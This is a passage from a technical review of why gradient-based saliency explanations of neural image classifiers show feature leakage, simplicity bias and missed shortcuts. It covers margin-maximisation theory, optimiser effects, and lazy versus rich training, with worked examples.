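They then built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top half. If leakage comes from the other examples, it should disappear in this dataset, since no example has a digit at the bottom. It did, and the gradients of both networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. The pattern was the same in both datasets, so its lines and edges alone cannot explain why gradients highlighted it in the first. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

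Convolutional networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top learned the digit's position, even though they apply the same filters everywhere. They scored only about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom. Shah and colleagues also checked on four standard image datasets whether noisy gradients might be left over from the random starting weights. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger.

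Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion also showed leakage on BlockMNIST. Occlusion covers part of the image with a patch and measures how the output changes. Adversarially trained networks did not show this leakage.

These experiments support the explanation that leakage comes from features in other examples. They are weaker evidence that margin maximisation is the cause, because the networks were finite and ResNet-18 doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

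### Sensitivity to every cluster

Frei and colleagues studied more general data and proved a result that holds at every KKT point. Their inputs come from k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_k have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. k must be small enough relative to d. For example, if the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, k can be of order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

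A robust two-layer network exists for these data, with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has incoming weights 4μⱼ/d, bias −2 and an output weight equal to its cluster's label. A typical input activates only its own cluster's neuron, and reversing the decision takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

Gradient flow does not find such a network when there are many clusters. Let z point along Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the training set, z can be chosen with length of order √(d/k) so that subtracting y·z from a new example with label y usually reverses the network's decision. The same z works for all inputs, at every KKT point and for any width, provided that each class has a fixed fraction of the clusters and the training set is large enough to include every cluster but not exponentially large.

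They explain the result by comparison with the linear model w = (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, which is sensitive to all k cluster directions. When the centres are exactly orthogonal, each term has squared length 1/d, so the gradient has squared length k/d. With k = 100, the input's own cluster accounts for 1% of this squared length and the other clusters account for 99%. In the robust network, the input's own cluster accounts for all of it. At a cluster centre, a perturbation of 0.1√d changes the linear model's decision, while changing the robust network's decision takes about 0.71√d.

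Frei and colleagues' proof is based on the idea that trained ReLU networks, although nonlinear, are also sensitive to all k directions. Their theorem applies to one perturbation that combines these directions. It implies that the average gradient along the path from x to x − yz has a component along the combined direction, but it doesn't establish how the gradient at x is divided among the clusters. The 1% figure is exact for the linear model but only suggestive for the network.

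### Feature averaging and how to avoid it

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, described the neurons more directly. Their data also come from clusters, with exactly orthogonal centres and roughly balanced classes. They train only the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network, using gradient descent from small random weights. They proved that each hidden neuron's weights approach a weighted average of cluster centres, with nearly equal weight on different clusters. Their result covers a finite number of training steps, so it does not depend on reaching the margin-maximising limit, which training approaches very slowly.

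Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this outcome in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, and their idealised version of the network makes the effect on explanations easy to calculate. One neuron points along the average of the positive centres and another along the average of the negative centres. At an input from a positive cluster, the positive neuron is active and contributes every positive centre equally to the gradient. The input is orthogonal to the negative centres except for noise, which therefore determines whether the negative neuron is active. With 50 positive and 50 negative clusters, the input's own cluster accounts for 2% of the squared gradient about half the time and 1% otherwise. Two inputs from the same cluster can therefore have different explanations, one that includes all 50 negative features and one that includes none.

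Changing the activation function may avoid this. Min and Vidal replace the neuron's output ReLU(w·x) with ReLU(w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1). For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that points at the average of many centres is at a wide angle to each, so it responds weakly. They conjecture that when p is at least 3 but not too large, training leads to neurons that each point at a single centre.

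For that idealised network, where the centres now have length 1, the gradient component along each centre μ is proportional to ReLU(μ·x)^(p−1). If p = 3 and noise gives x an inner product of 0.1 with an absent cluster's centre, that cluster's component is 1% as large as the component for x's own cluster, so the explanation would be almost entirely instance-specific.

Min and Vidal proved that both idealised networks classify accurately but differ greatly in robustness. With K clusters, the critical perturbation length is 1/√K for the averaging network and √2/2 for the other, or 0.1 and 0.71 when K = 100. They conjecture that training leads to these networks, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. Li and colleagues have since proved, in their own setting, that ReLU neurons average the cluster centres. Min and Vidal also note that earlier work used a similar cosine penalty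 to make networks easier to interpret.

More detailed labels are another remedy. Li and colleagues proved that the same kind of network learns the individual features if it is trained to identify the cluster as well as the class. The resulting two-class classifier has the best possible order of robustness. The proof is about robustness, not explanations, but it suggests that labelling photographs by breed could make a cat-or-dog classifier's explanations more specific, even if nobody needs to know the breed.

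### Whether leakage is an error

Leakage is arguably not a mistake, because the gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity to its inputs. In the ten-coordinate example, the network labels the input (1, 0, 0, …) positive. Lowering x₂ from 0 to −2 changes the total signal from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision, so the network does use x₂ and a large gradient there is accurate. Similarly, in BlockMNIST, drawing a digit in the uninformative half could well change the network's score.

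Shah and colleagues accept that gradients reflect such counterfactual changes and call this intuitive in hindsight. They reply that people use explanations to find the regions that matter most for the prediction on the particular image being explained. Someone who sees the uninformative half highlighted would wrongly conclude that the pattern there influenced the prediction, since deleting the pattern almost never changes the outcome.

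The reply is right about local sensitivity and about which features the network uses, but it does not show that the gradient identifies instance-specific features. What could change a prediction and what in the input led to it are different questions, and a single gradient is not always enough to answer both. The network with separate neurons for each coordinate has the opposite problem. Its gradient at (1, 0, 0, …) is zero for x₂, which correctly reflects that x₂ did not lead to the prediction. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores x₂, because lowering x₂ to −2 would still reverse the network's decision.

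The task also does not require local sensitivity to absent features, since both networks label all ten possible inputs correctly but only one reacts to small changes in x₂. Leakage therefore accurately describes the model that training selected, though a different model with the same predictions on the data would not show leakage.

### Multiplying by the input

Input times gradient looks like an easy fix, because multiplying by the input removes any absent feature whose value is zero from the explanation. In the ten-coordinate case, the result is non-zero only at the signal coordinate, so it identifies the instance-specific feature perfectly. With slight noise, the absent features get only a little credit.

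This works only because zero happens to mean "absent". Suppose someone adds 1 to every coordinate and adjusts the network's biases so that every score stays the same. The gradient does not change either, but the product does:

| Value of an absent feature | Label | First five coordinates | Signal coordinate's share of input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| 0 | −1 | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |
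| 1 | +1 | (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 33% |
| 1 | −1 | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0% |
| 10 | +1 | (11, 10, 10, 10, 10) | 22% |
| 10 | −1 | (9, 10, 10, 10, 10) | 18% |

With a shift of 1, the explanation of a negative example attributes everything to the four absent features and nothing to the signal. As the shift grows, each feature's share approaches one fifth, as in the raw gradient. Retraining the network on the shifted inputs could also change the gradient itself, because the weights at a KKT point are sums of training inputs.

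Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same shares as the table, because this network's gradient points in the same direction everywhere. They recover the signal if the baseline shifts with the data. In general, the baseline has to represent the absence of a feature, so choosing one requires knowing how the data encode absence. Zero is a reasonable choice for a white digit on a black background, but not for black ink on white paper or after the average has been subtracted from every pixel, as is common.

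In BlockMNIST, the half of each image without the digit contains a pattern of lines with nonzero pixels. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore doesn't remove it from those lines, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients leak on this dataset.

### How closely real networks fit the theory

The formula for the gradient as a sum of training inputs is exact only at a KKT point, and networks approach such points slowly. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data and had reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, and ordinary training stops long before that point.

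Ji and Telgarsky found more stable behaviour on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The margins of individual examples stabilised in a version of AlexNet without biases, which the theory covers, and in a DenseNet, whose biases and skip connections put it outside the theory. They too trained their networks far longer than usual and increased the step size as the loss shrank. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the prediction surface of a wide network kept changing after the network first classified every example correctly, so an explanation computed at that point could differ from one computed at the end of training.

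*ImpMIA* provides indirect evidence from a more ordinary network, a ResNet-18 trained for 400 passes over its data with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The researchers took a pool of images, some from the training set, and calculated the gradient of each image's margin with respect to the network's parameters. They then looked for coefficients that make a weighted sum of these gradients match the parameters, as the KKT conditions require. If the conditions hold approximately, training images should get larger coefficients than the others.

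On CIFAR-10, the coefficients ranked a random training image above a random non-training image 81% of the time, but the size of the loss gradient did equally well. The coefficients were much better than gradient size at identifying a few training images with very few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they found 2.76% of the training images, compared with 0.11% for gradient size. On the more varied CIFAR-100, they found 14.86%, compared with 0.10%.

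So the parameters of a realistic network contain some trace of the structure the theorem predicts. This is much weaker than showing that the weighted sum reproduces the parameters accurately, as the input gradient formula requires. It also does not show which neurons different images share, which determines leakage.

For networks trained with the squared loss, the closest theoretical result is approximate. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* compares gradient descent's solution with the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, for networks with one or two neurons. With n examples and d independent coordinates of equal variance, where d is much larger than n, the distance between the two solutions is small but not zero, of order √(n/d). In the smallest-norm solution, each neuron fits only a subset of the examples, and the subset can depend on the data.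 A neuron's contribution to the gradient is then approximately a combination of the training inputs in its subset, so here too the explanation depends on which examples activate which neurons.

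## Preference for simple features

In the ten-coordinate example, all coordinates were equally hard to learn, and margin maximisation gave the five informative ones equal weight. When features differ in difficulty, networks often rely on the simplest one and neglect others that predict the label equally well. This is called simplicity bias. A gradient explanation can describe such a network accurately without showing that the neglected features exist. Most of the theory and experiments concern predictions or weights, so their consequences for gradients are largely inferred.

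### Linear and slab features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which the simplicity of each feature is precisely defined. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates the classes. In a slab feature, the classes occupy alternating intervals, or slabs, so a feature with five slabs needs four thresholds.

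Their main dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across test examples and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature reduced this measure to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slab features together left it at 1.0, and the distribution of logits stayed essentially the same. A wider network ignored 249 complex features in the same way. Networks trained without the linear feature used the slabs to reach 100% accuracy, so the slabs were learnable.

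The pattern was similar for images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Networks even relied on a noisy linear feature that could predict only 95% of labels when more complex seven-slab features could predict all of them, and they made errors on about 5% of test examples.

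Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In their data, the first of the d input coordinates is a linear feature equal to the label, the second is a three-slab feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and the rest are noise. After a bounded number of training steps, each hidden neuron's weight on the linear feature is larger than its weight on the slab feature by a factor of at least order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

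The theorem's result for weights carries over to the input gradient, which sums the active neurons' incoming weights, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight. Training pushes every neuron's linear weight towards the sign of its output weight, so the linear contributions reinforce each other. The slab contributions are too small to match them, even if they all have the same sign. The linear component of the gradient is therefore also larger than the slab component by a factor of order √d. The theorem's upper bound for the slab coordinate is of the same order as its bound for a typical noise coordinate, so someone reading the gradient may be unable to distinguish the slab coordinate, a perfect predictor, from noise.

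### Gradient starvation

One cause of this neglect is that under the logistic loss, as in linear models, an example changes the weights less as its score rises. Once one feature has raised the scores, little training signal remains for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and studied it for features that differ in frequency.

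A small linear model shows the size of the effect. Suppose feature x₁ appears in every example and x₂ in only a tenth of them, and each feature, when present, adds its weight (w₁ or w₂) to the margin, which is the score multiplied by the ±1 label. Under gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, w₂ is only 0.41 when w₁ reaches 5. Without x₁ in the data, w₂ would have reached about 2.8 in the same time. Later, w₁ grows like log t and w₂ only like log log t, so x₂'s share of the input gradient shrinks towards zero.

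Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed a preference for simple features in a network with 500 hidden units and two input coordinates. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the data slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes, and the new network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary. The vertical component of the second network's input gradient should therefore be close to zero, although the vertical coordinate is still informative.

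Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem covers the lazy regime, in which parameters barely move and the network acts as a fixed kernel method. In this setting, a feature is one of the independent directions in which the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and each feature has a numerical strength. One feature starves another if increasing the first's strength lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that, with two coupled features and two classes, the stronger feature starves the weaker one. These features are not sets of pixels, so the theorem does not directly describe the input gradient. It did suggest a remedy, which is to penalise the squares of the logits instead of the squares of the weights. This holds back the strong feature, and it restored the curved boundary in the two-coordinate example.

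Simplicity bias can also grow during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when training starts from very small weights, the neurons that matter soon cluster around a few directions, whose number does not depend on the network's width. They also showed that for one family of datasets that no straight line can separate, the bias intensifies late in training, assuming a four-neuron version of the network converges. An explanation computed midway through training may therefore include features that are absent from a later one.

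### Dependence on a low-dimensional projection

Shuffling features works only if we know what the features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a definition that does not need a list of them. A model has low-dimensional dependence if there is a projection P onto a few directions of input space that meets two conditions:

- Replacing the part of an input outside P with the same part of another example hardly changes the model's output.
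- A separate model trained only on the part outside P still predicts the label accurately.

The second condition matters because ignoring directions that contain no information would not be a bias.

Their main theorem concerns the rich regime, in which the hidden layer adapts to the task. The coordinates are independent given the label. A single threshold separates the classes on x₁, with a gap of γ ≥ 1 on each side of zero. No single threshold works for any other coordinate, but at least one of them still determines the label. If gradient flow on an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, and some technical conditions hold, the network it reaches is proportional to

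ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁).

This has the same two-neuron form as the classifier that produces feature leakage, with γx₁ in place of the total signal. The formula holds at every input, so the gradient is exactly zero in every coordinate except x₁.

Shah and colleagues define margin differently from this theorem and the leakage theorem. They measure the distance from the data to the decision boundary, while the theorems measure the smallest score relative to the size of the parameters. A network with simplicity bias can therefore have the small margin that Shah and colleagues report and still be a maximum-margin classifier in the theorems' sense. Using every slab feature would move the boundary further from the data, but turning alternating intervals into a score takes extra neurons and larger weights.

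For the lazy regime, Morwani and colleagues proved a weaker result on a more specialised dataset with many coordinates. They proved that replacing everything except x₁ does not change the predicted label, but they did not prove that the logit stays the same.

They then tested real images. They passed each image through a pretrained ResNet-50, which turned it into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with 100 hidden units on those. For networks trained in the rich regime, they took P from the main directions of the first-layer weights and swapped the remaining part between images:

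| Dataset | Directions in P | Accuracy | Accuracy after swap | Relative change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 29% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 34% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 25% |
| Digits with photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 39% |

The predicted labels depended mostly on a few directions, but swapping the rest still changed the logits considerably. In the lazy regime, the first-layer weights pointed in many directions, so Morwani and colleagues had to search for a suitable projection P. They found projections with 1 to 15 directions, and swapping the remaining directions changed the logits by 25% to 56%.

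### What follows for gradients

If a model depends only on Px, we can write it as f(x) = g(Px). Moving the input perpendicular to the row space of P doesn't change the output, so the gradient lies entirely within that space. Gradients of such models should highlight the features the model uses and leave out available features it doesn't use, even if those predict the label well.

Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, which does not guarantee small gradients outside P. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be +1 or −1, and f(x) = x₁ + 0.9x₂. Swapping x₂ between examples never changes the predicted label, but the gradient gives x₂ 90% of the importance of x₁. The lazy-regime theorem does not rule this out.

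The gradient can rank a feature highly even when swapping that feature's values never changes the logit, because swapping compares outputs at separate points and doesn't measure slopes. Let x₂ take only the values −1, 0 and 1, as in the three-slab feature, and let f(x) = x₁ + sin(πx₂). The sine is zero at all three values, so every swap leaves the logit unchanged. But its slope at those values is π or −π, so the gradient ranks x₂ above x₁, with a magnitude more than three times as large.

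A bound on the slope also requires the function to be smooth. If the output changes by at most ε over a distance of √(2ε/M) in some direction, and the derivative in that direction changes at a rate of at most M, then the derivative is at most √(2εM). With ε = 0.01, this is 0.14 for M = 1 and 1.4 for M = 100. The derivative of a ReLU network jumps when a neuron switches on or off, so no finite M works across such a jump.

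Some experimental evidence suggests that gradients concentrate on the simple feature. Shah and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, which are single small changes that reverse a network's decisions on many inputs at once. In the dataset with five-slab features, 99.6% of the best perturbation's magnitude was in the linear feature. In the combined images, 99.3% was in the digit. This supports the prediction because effective perturbations tend to follow directions to which the network is sensitive, but it does not measure the gradient at individual inputs.

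A network that depends on only a few directions can still depend on many pixels. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated their synthetic data before training, so the linear feature was a mixture of all the raw coordinates. A gradient that pointed exactly along this feature would give most of those coordinates some importance. In the ResNet-50 experiments, each direction in P is a combination of 2,048 learned features, and the pixels that affect it can differ from image to image. Averaging information from many gradients can reveal the shared directions better than a single heat map.

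### SGD and Adam

The choice of optimiser can change which features a network uses. In linear models it changes the norm that training minimises, and in nonlinear networks it can also determine whether the network learns a second feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on data with one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent.

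Under gradient flow, every neuron in a two-layer ReLU network provably aligns with the horizontal axis, so the decision boundary is straight. Under sign descent, which is Adam without momentum, the neurons with positive output weights point diagonally up or down, so the boundary is bent. The proofs assume unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. Experiments with finite data, the logistic loss and ordinary Adam produced boundaries with similar shapes.

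We can work out the explanations from the neurons' directions. The gradient descent network is proportional to x₁, so its gradient never includes x₂. The sign descent network is proportional to

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2ReLU(−x₁).

In one of Vasudeva and colleagues' simulations, the upper positive cluster is centred at (0.225, 0.3) and the negative cluster at (−0.375, 0). At the upper positive centre, the gradient is proportional to (1, 1), so both coordinates have equal importance. At the negative centre, it is proportional to (1, 0), as under gradient descent. However, raising x₂ above 1.125 from the negative centre would change the decision, so the network uses x₂ even though the local explanation of a negative example omits it.

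The researchers added a coloured patch to images that matched the class during training and had the wrong colour at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, and 86% with Adam. They repeated the test with digits and photographs, where the digit agreed with the label in only 95% of training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Both networks still relied heavily on the digit, so we should expect both networks' gradients to highlight it.

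Adam does not always favour the harder feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) gave every handwritten digit an added bright pixel whose position identified its class, then tested networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher best accuracy during training than Muon. At full intensity, the setting of their main experiment, SGD also outperformed Adam. When the pixel was brighter still, Muon did better.

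The proposed explanation comes from two-layer linear networks, in which gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, while an idealised Muon learns all patterns at the same speed. SGD therefore concentrates on the digit or the pixel, whichever is stronger. In the main experiment, the final SGD network relied more on the digit and the final Muon network more on the pixel, although both had trained on the same images, so accurate explanations of the two networks would have to differ.

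Gradient size is also a poor measure of how much each feature contributes. Suppose a single pixel with intensity 0.1 raises a model's logit by 1, and a digit made of 100 pixels with intensity 1 raises it by another 1. If the model is linear over this range, the derivative is 10 for the single pixel and averages 0.01 for the digit's pixels. The single pixel's derivative is 1,000 times the average for the digit's pixels, although the two features contribute equally. Multiplying the gradient by the input reduces this ratio to 100.

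### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a short step uphill in the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. It is designed to find flat minima, which may also affect how stable explanations are. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that it also helps networks learn harder features. The uphill step temporarily weakens features the network has already learned well. This gives more weight to examples that the harder features do not yet fit, and makes updates to those features larger relative to updates to the others.

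They measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to recognise each feature. The classifier's error on the harder feature fell from 20.9% with SGD to 15.1% with SAM on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and from 12.7% to 10.2% on digits with photographs. On Waterbirds it fell less, from 21.8% to 19.7%.

These numbers measure what the hidden layer encodes, whereas a logit gradient depends on what the output uses. In the simplified model that Springer and colleagues analysed, lengthening SAM's uphill step barely changed the ratio between the output weights of the hard and easy features. SAM could therefore improve the encoding of a feature without making it much more prominent in the explanation.

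Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, obtained a result that applies directly to gradients, because their model is linear in its input. Each coefficient is the product of two trained weights, which start out equal, and there is one training example. The coefficient of a feature with strength μⱼ grows at the rate

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

up to a common rescaling of time. Here ρ is the length of the uphill step, and n measures the overall size of the weights, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

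In one of their simulations, the strengths are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, ρ is 1 and every weight starts at 0.4, so n is initially about 7.8. The weakest feature's coefficient then grows at a rate of about 3.9, while the strongest feature's shrinks at about 0.4. Under gradient descent, both would grow, at rates of 8 and 16. If training with SAM gets past this phase, n grows and the strongest feature becomes dominant, so the model's explanation ranks the weakest feature first early in training and the strongest first later. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients converges, the limit is the same as for gradient descent. A theorem about the limit therefore doesn't describe this reversal in the ranking.

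They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a hidden layer and shows the result as a heat map. The maps emphasized the background relatively more with SAM than with gradient descent. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison is qualitative, and the background pixels may not be features anyone would want the network to use.

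### Whether gradients expose shortcuts

A shortcut is a simple feature, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays, that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. Simplicity bias makes networks likely to use shortcuts, and if a network uses the tag, the gradient should highlight it in any image that has one. But detecting a shortcut also requires an image that contains it, a way to tell that the model relies on it, and a reader who recognises the problem.

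Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as reliant on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if less than 10% moved for every signal. They then compared each explanation with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and usually far below 0.1 for unrelated ones.

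For the plain gradient on images with a tag, the average similarities were:

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The gradient highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but the maps of normal models looked nearly as suspicious, and slightly more suspicious on dogs. The gradient therefore failed as evidence of which features a model uses. A normal model can react to small changes in the tag's pixels even if adding the whole tag rarely changes its decision. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave similar results, and all the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

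On images without the tag, the plain gradients of the two kinds of model had an average similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. Training on the tag may have changed the maps even there, but this is hard to judge without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other. Despite the low similarity, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may help detect unknown spurious correlations. Comparing a reliant model with a normal one is a way to evaluate explanation methods, but someone auditing a single model usually has no normal version to compare it with.

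In a separate study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad median was still 3 when participants were warned about possible spurious signals. SmoothGrad maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell below 3 only in the group that received both a warning and a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

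This seems partly a failure by the participants, since SmoothGrad maps of reliant models did resemble the ideal map on dog photographs with a tag (0.76). But the maps of normal models resembled it almost as closely (0.73), so participants had some reason to hesitate. A blurred background is different because a heat map can show where a model is sensitive but not which property of those pixels matters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) gives an even harder example, in which networks can predict a person's sex from a brain scan. Clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved, so they might be unable to interpret even an accurate map.

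A gradient explanation can miss a shortcut because the explained image does not contain it. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not show the missing patch when applied to one of these mistakes. Tracing the prediction back to influential training images, and then to the important pixels in those images, revealed the patch.

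More recent methods combine explanations from many images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that shortcuts remain difficult to find with standard explanation tools, especially when the shortcuts are complex. It describes methods that cluster heat maps before an expert reviews them. Achara and colleagues audit a whole dataset quantitatively instead of inspecting single images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to find recurring patterns when the shortcuts are unknown and vary between images. It then tests whether masking or suppressing the regions it finds changes the model's performance. This kind of test can separate regions the model uses from regions where it is only sensitive to small changes, which the gradients in the tag experiment could not do.

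## Lazy and rich training

Simplicity bias can occur in both lazy and rich training, but in rich training the hidden layers also adapt to the task, which lets the network learn which directions of input space to ignore. A lazy network's parameters barely move, so it acts as a fixed kernel method. It predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs, using a similarity measure that training doesn't change. The consequences for gradients in nonlinear networks are again largely inferred.

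### What sets the regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a network with its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters w around their starting values w₀. The linearised model is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input. Training is lazy if the network and its linearisation stay close together until training stops. For the squared loss, this happens when

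κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f(w₀) − y is the initial error on the training data, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. When κ is small, training can remove the error before the first derivative changes noticeably.

Multiplying the network's output by α makes κ shrink like 1/α, as long as the initial output stays bounded, because smaller parameter changes are then enough to fit the data. Larger starting weights have the same effect in a homogeneous network, because they scale up its output. A two-layer network with m hidden units becomes lazy as m grows if its output is scaled by 1/√m, but not if it is scaled by 1/m. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) finds that training is lazy when α√h is large, where h is the network's width. *Get rich quick* (2024)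 and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) both describe how a difference in size between layers can cause lazy training even when the starting weights are small.

Successful image classifiers do not seem to be fully lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10. The networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training, but their linearised versions reached only 61.7% and 56.7%. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with nonlinear networks in which standard initialisations were at the edge of the lazy regime. The explanations of ordinary networks may therefore fall between the lazy and rich extremes.

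### The gradient of a lazy network

If a lazy network reaches zero squared loss, its output has the form

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the untrained network and the xᵢ are the training inputs. The tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at x and x′, taken at the starting weights. Training determines only the coefficients cᵢ. Differentiating with respect to the input gives

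∇f(x) = ∇f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ₓK(x, xᵢ).

Chizat and colleagues remove f₀ in some experiments by giving each hidden unit a twin with the opposite output weight. For a very wide, fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, K depends only on the lengths of its two inputs and the angle between them, so rotating both inputs leaves it unchanged. The gradient of such a kernel has the form Aᵢxᵢ + Bᵢx, where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are numbers that also depend only on lengths and angles. With f₀ = 0, the explanation is therefore

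∇f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢAᵢxᵢ + (Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ)x.

The labels affect only the cᵢ, one per example, so they can change how much each example counts but not how much each coordinate counts within it. Training therefore never makes the kernel less sensitive to an irrelevant coordinate. That coordinate's derivative becomes small only if the contributions of different examples cancel, which usually takes many examples.

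The gradient at a KKT point is also a weighted sum of training inputs, but training influences which neurons two inputs both activate, whereas in a lazy ReLU network the random starting weights determine this. If the lazy network has no biases, each input activates about half the neurons, and two inputs at right angles share about a quarter of all neurons, even if they have no features in common.

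The lazy solution can be calculated exactly for the ten-coordinate dataset, where a single +1 or −1 among the first five coordinates gives the label. Every training input x′ has an opposite, −x′, with the opposite label. In a very wide two-layer ReLU network without biases, each such pair contributes K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) to the learned function, and this difference is proportional to x·x′. A lazy network that starts from zero output therefore learns f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. Its gradient is the same at every input and gives all five coordinates equal weight, as in the margin-maximising network. Feature leakage can therefore occur without rich training.

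### Diagonal linear networks

Woodworth and colleagues worked out the whole transition between the regimes for a model that is linear in its input. Its weights are βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and all the uᵢ and vᵢ start at α, so every βᵢ starts at zero. This is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each input has its own hidden units. They proved that if gradient flow on the squared loss reaches zero error, it ends at the perfect fit that minimises

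Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so the solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm as α shrinks.

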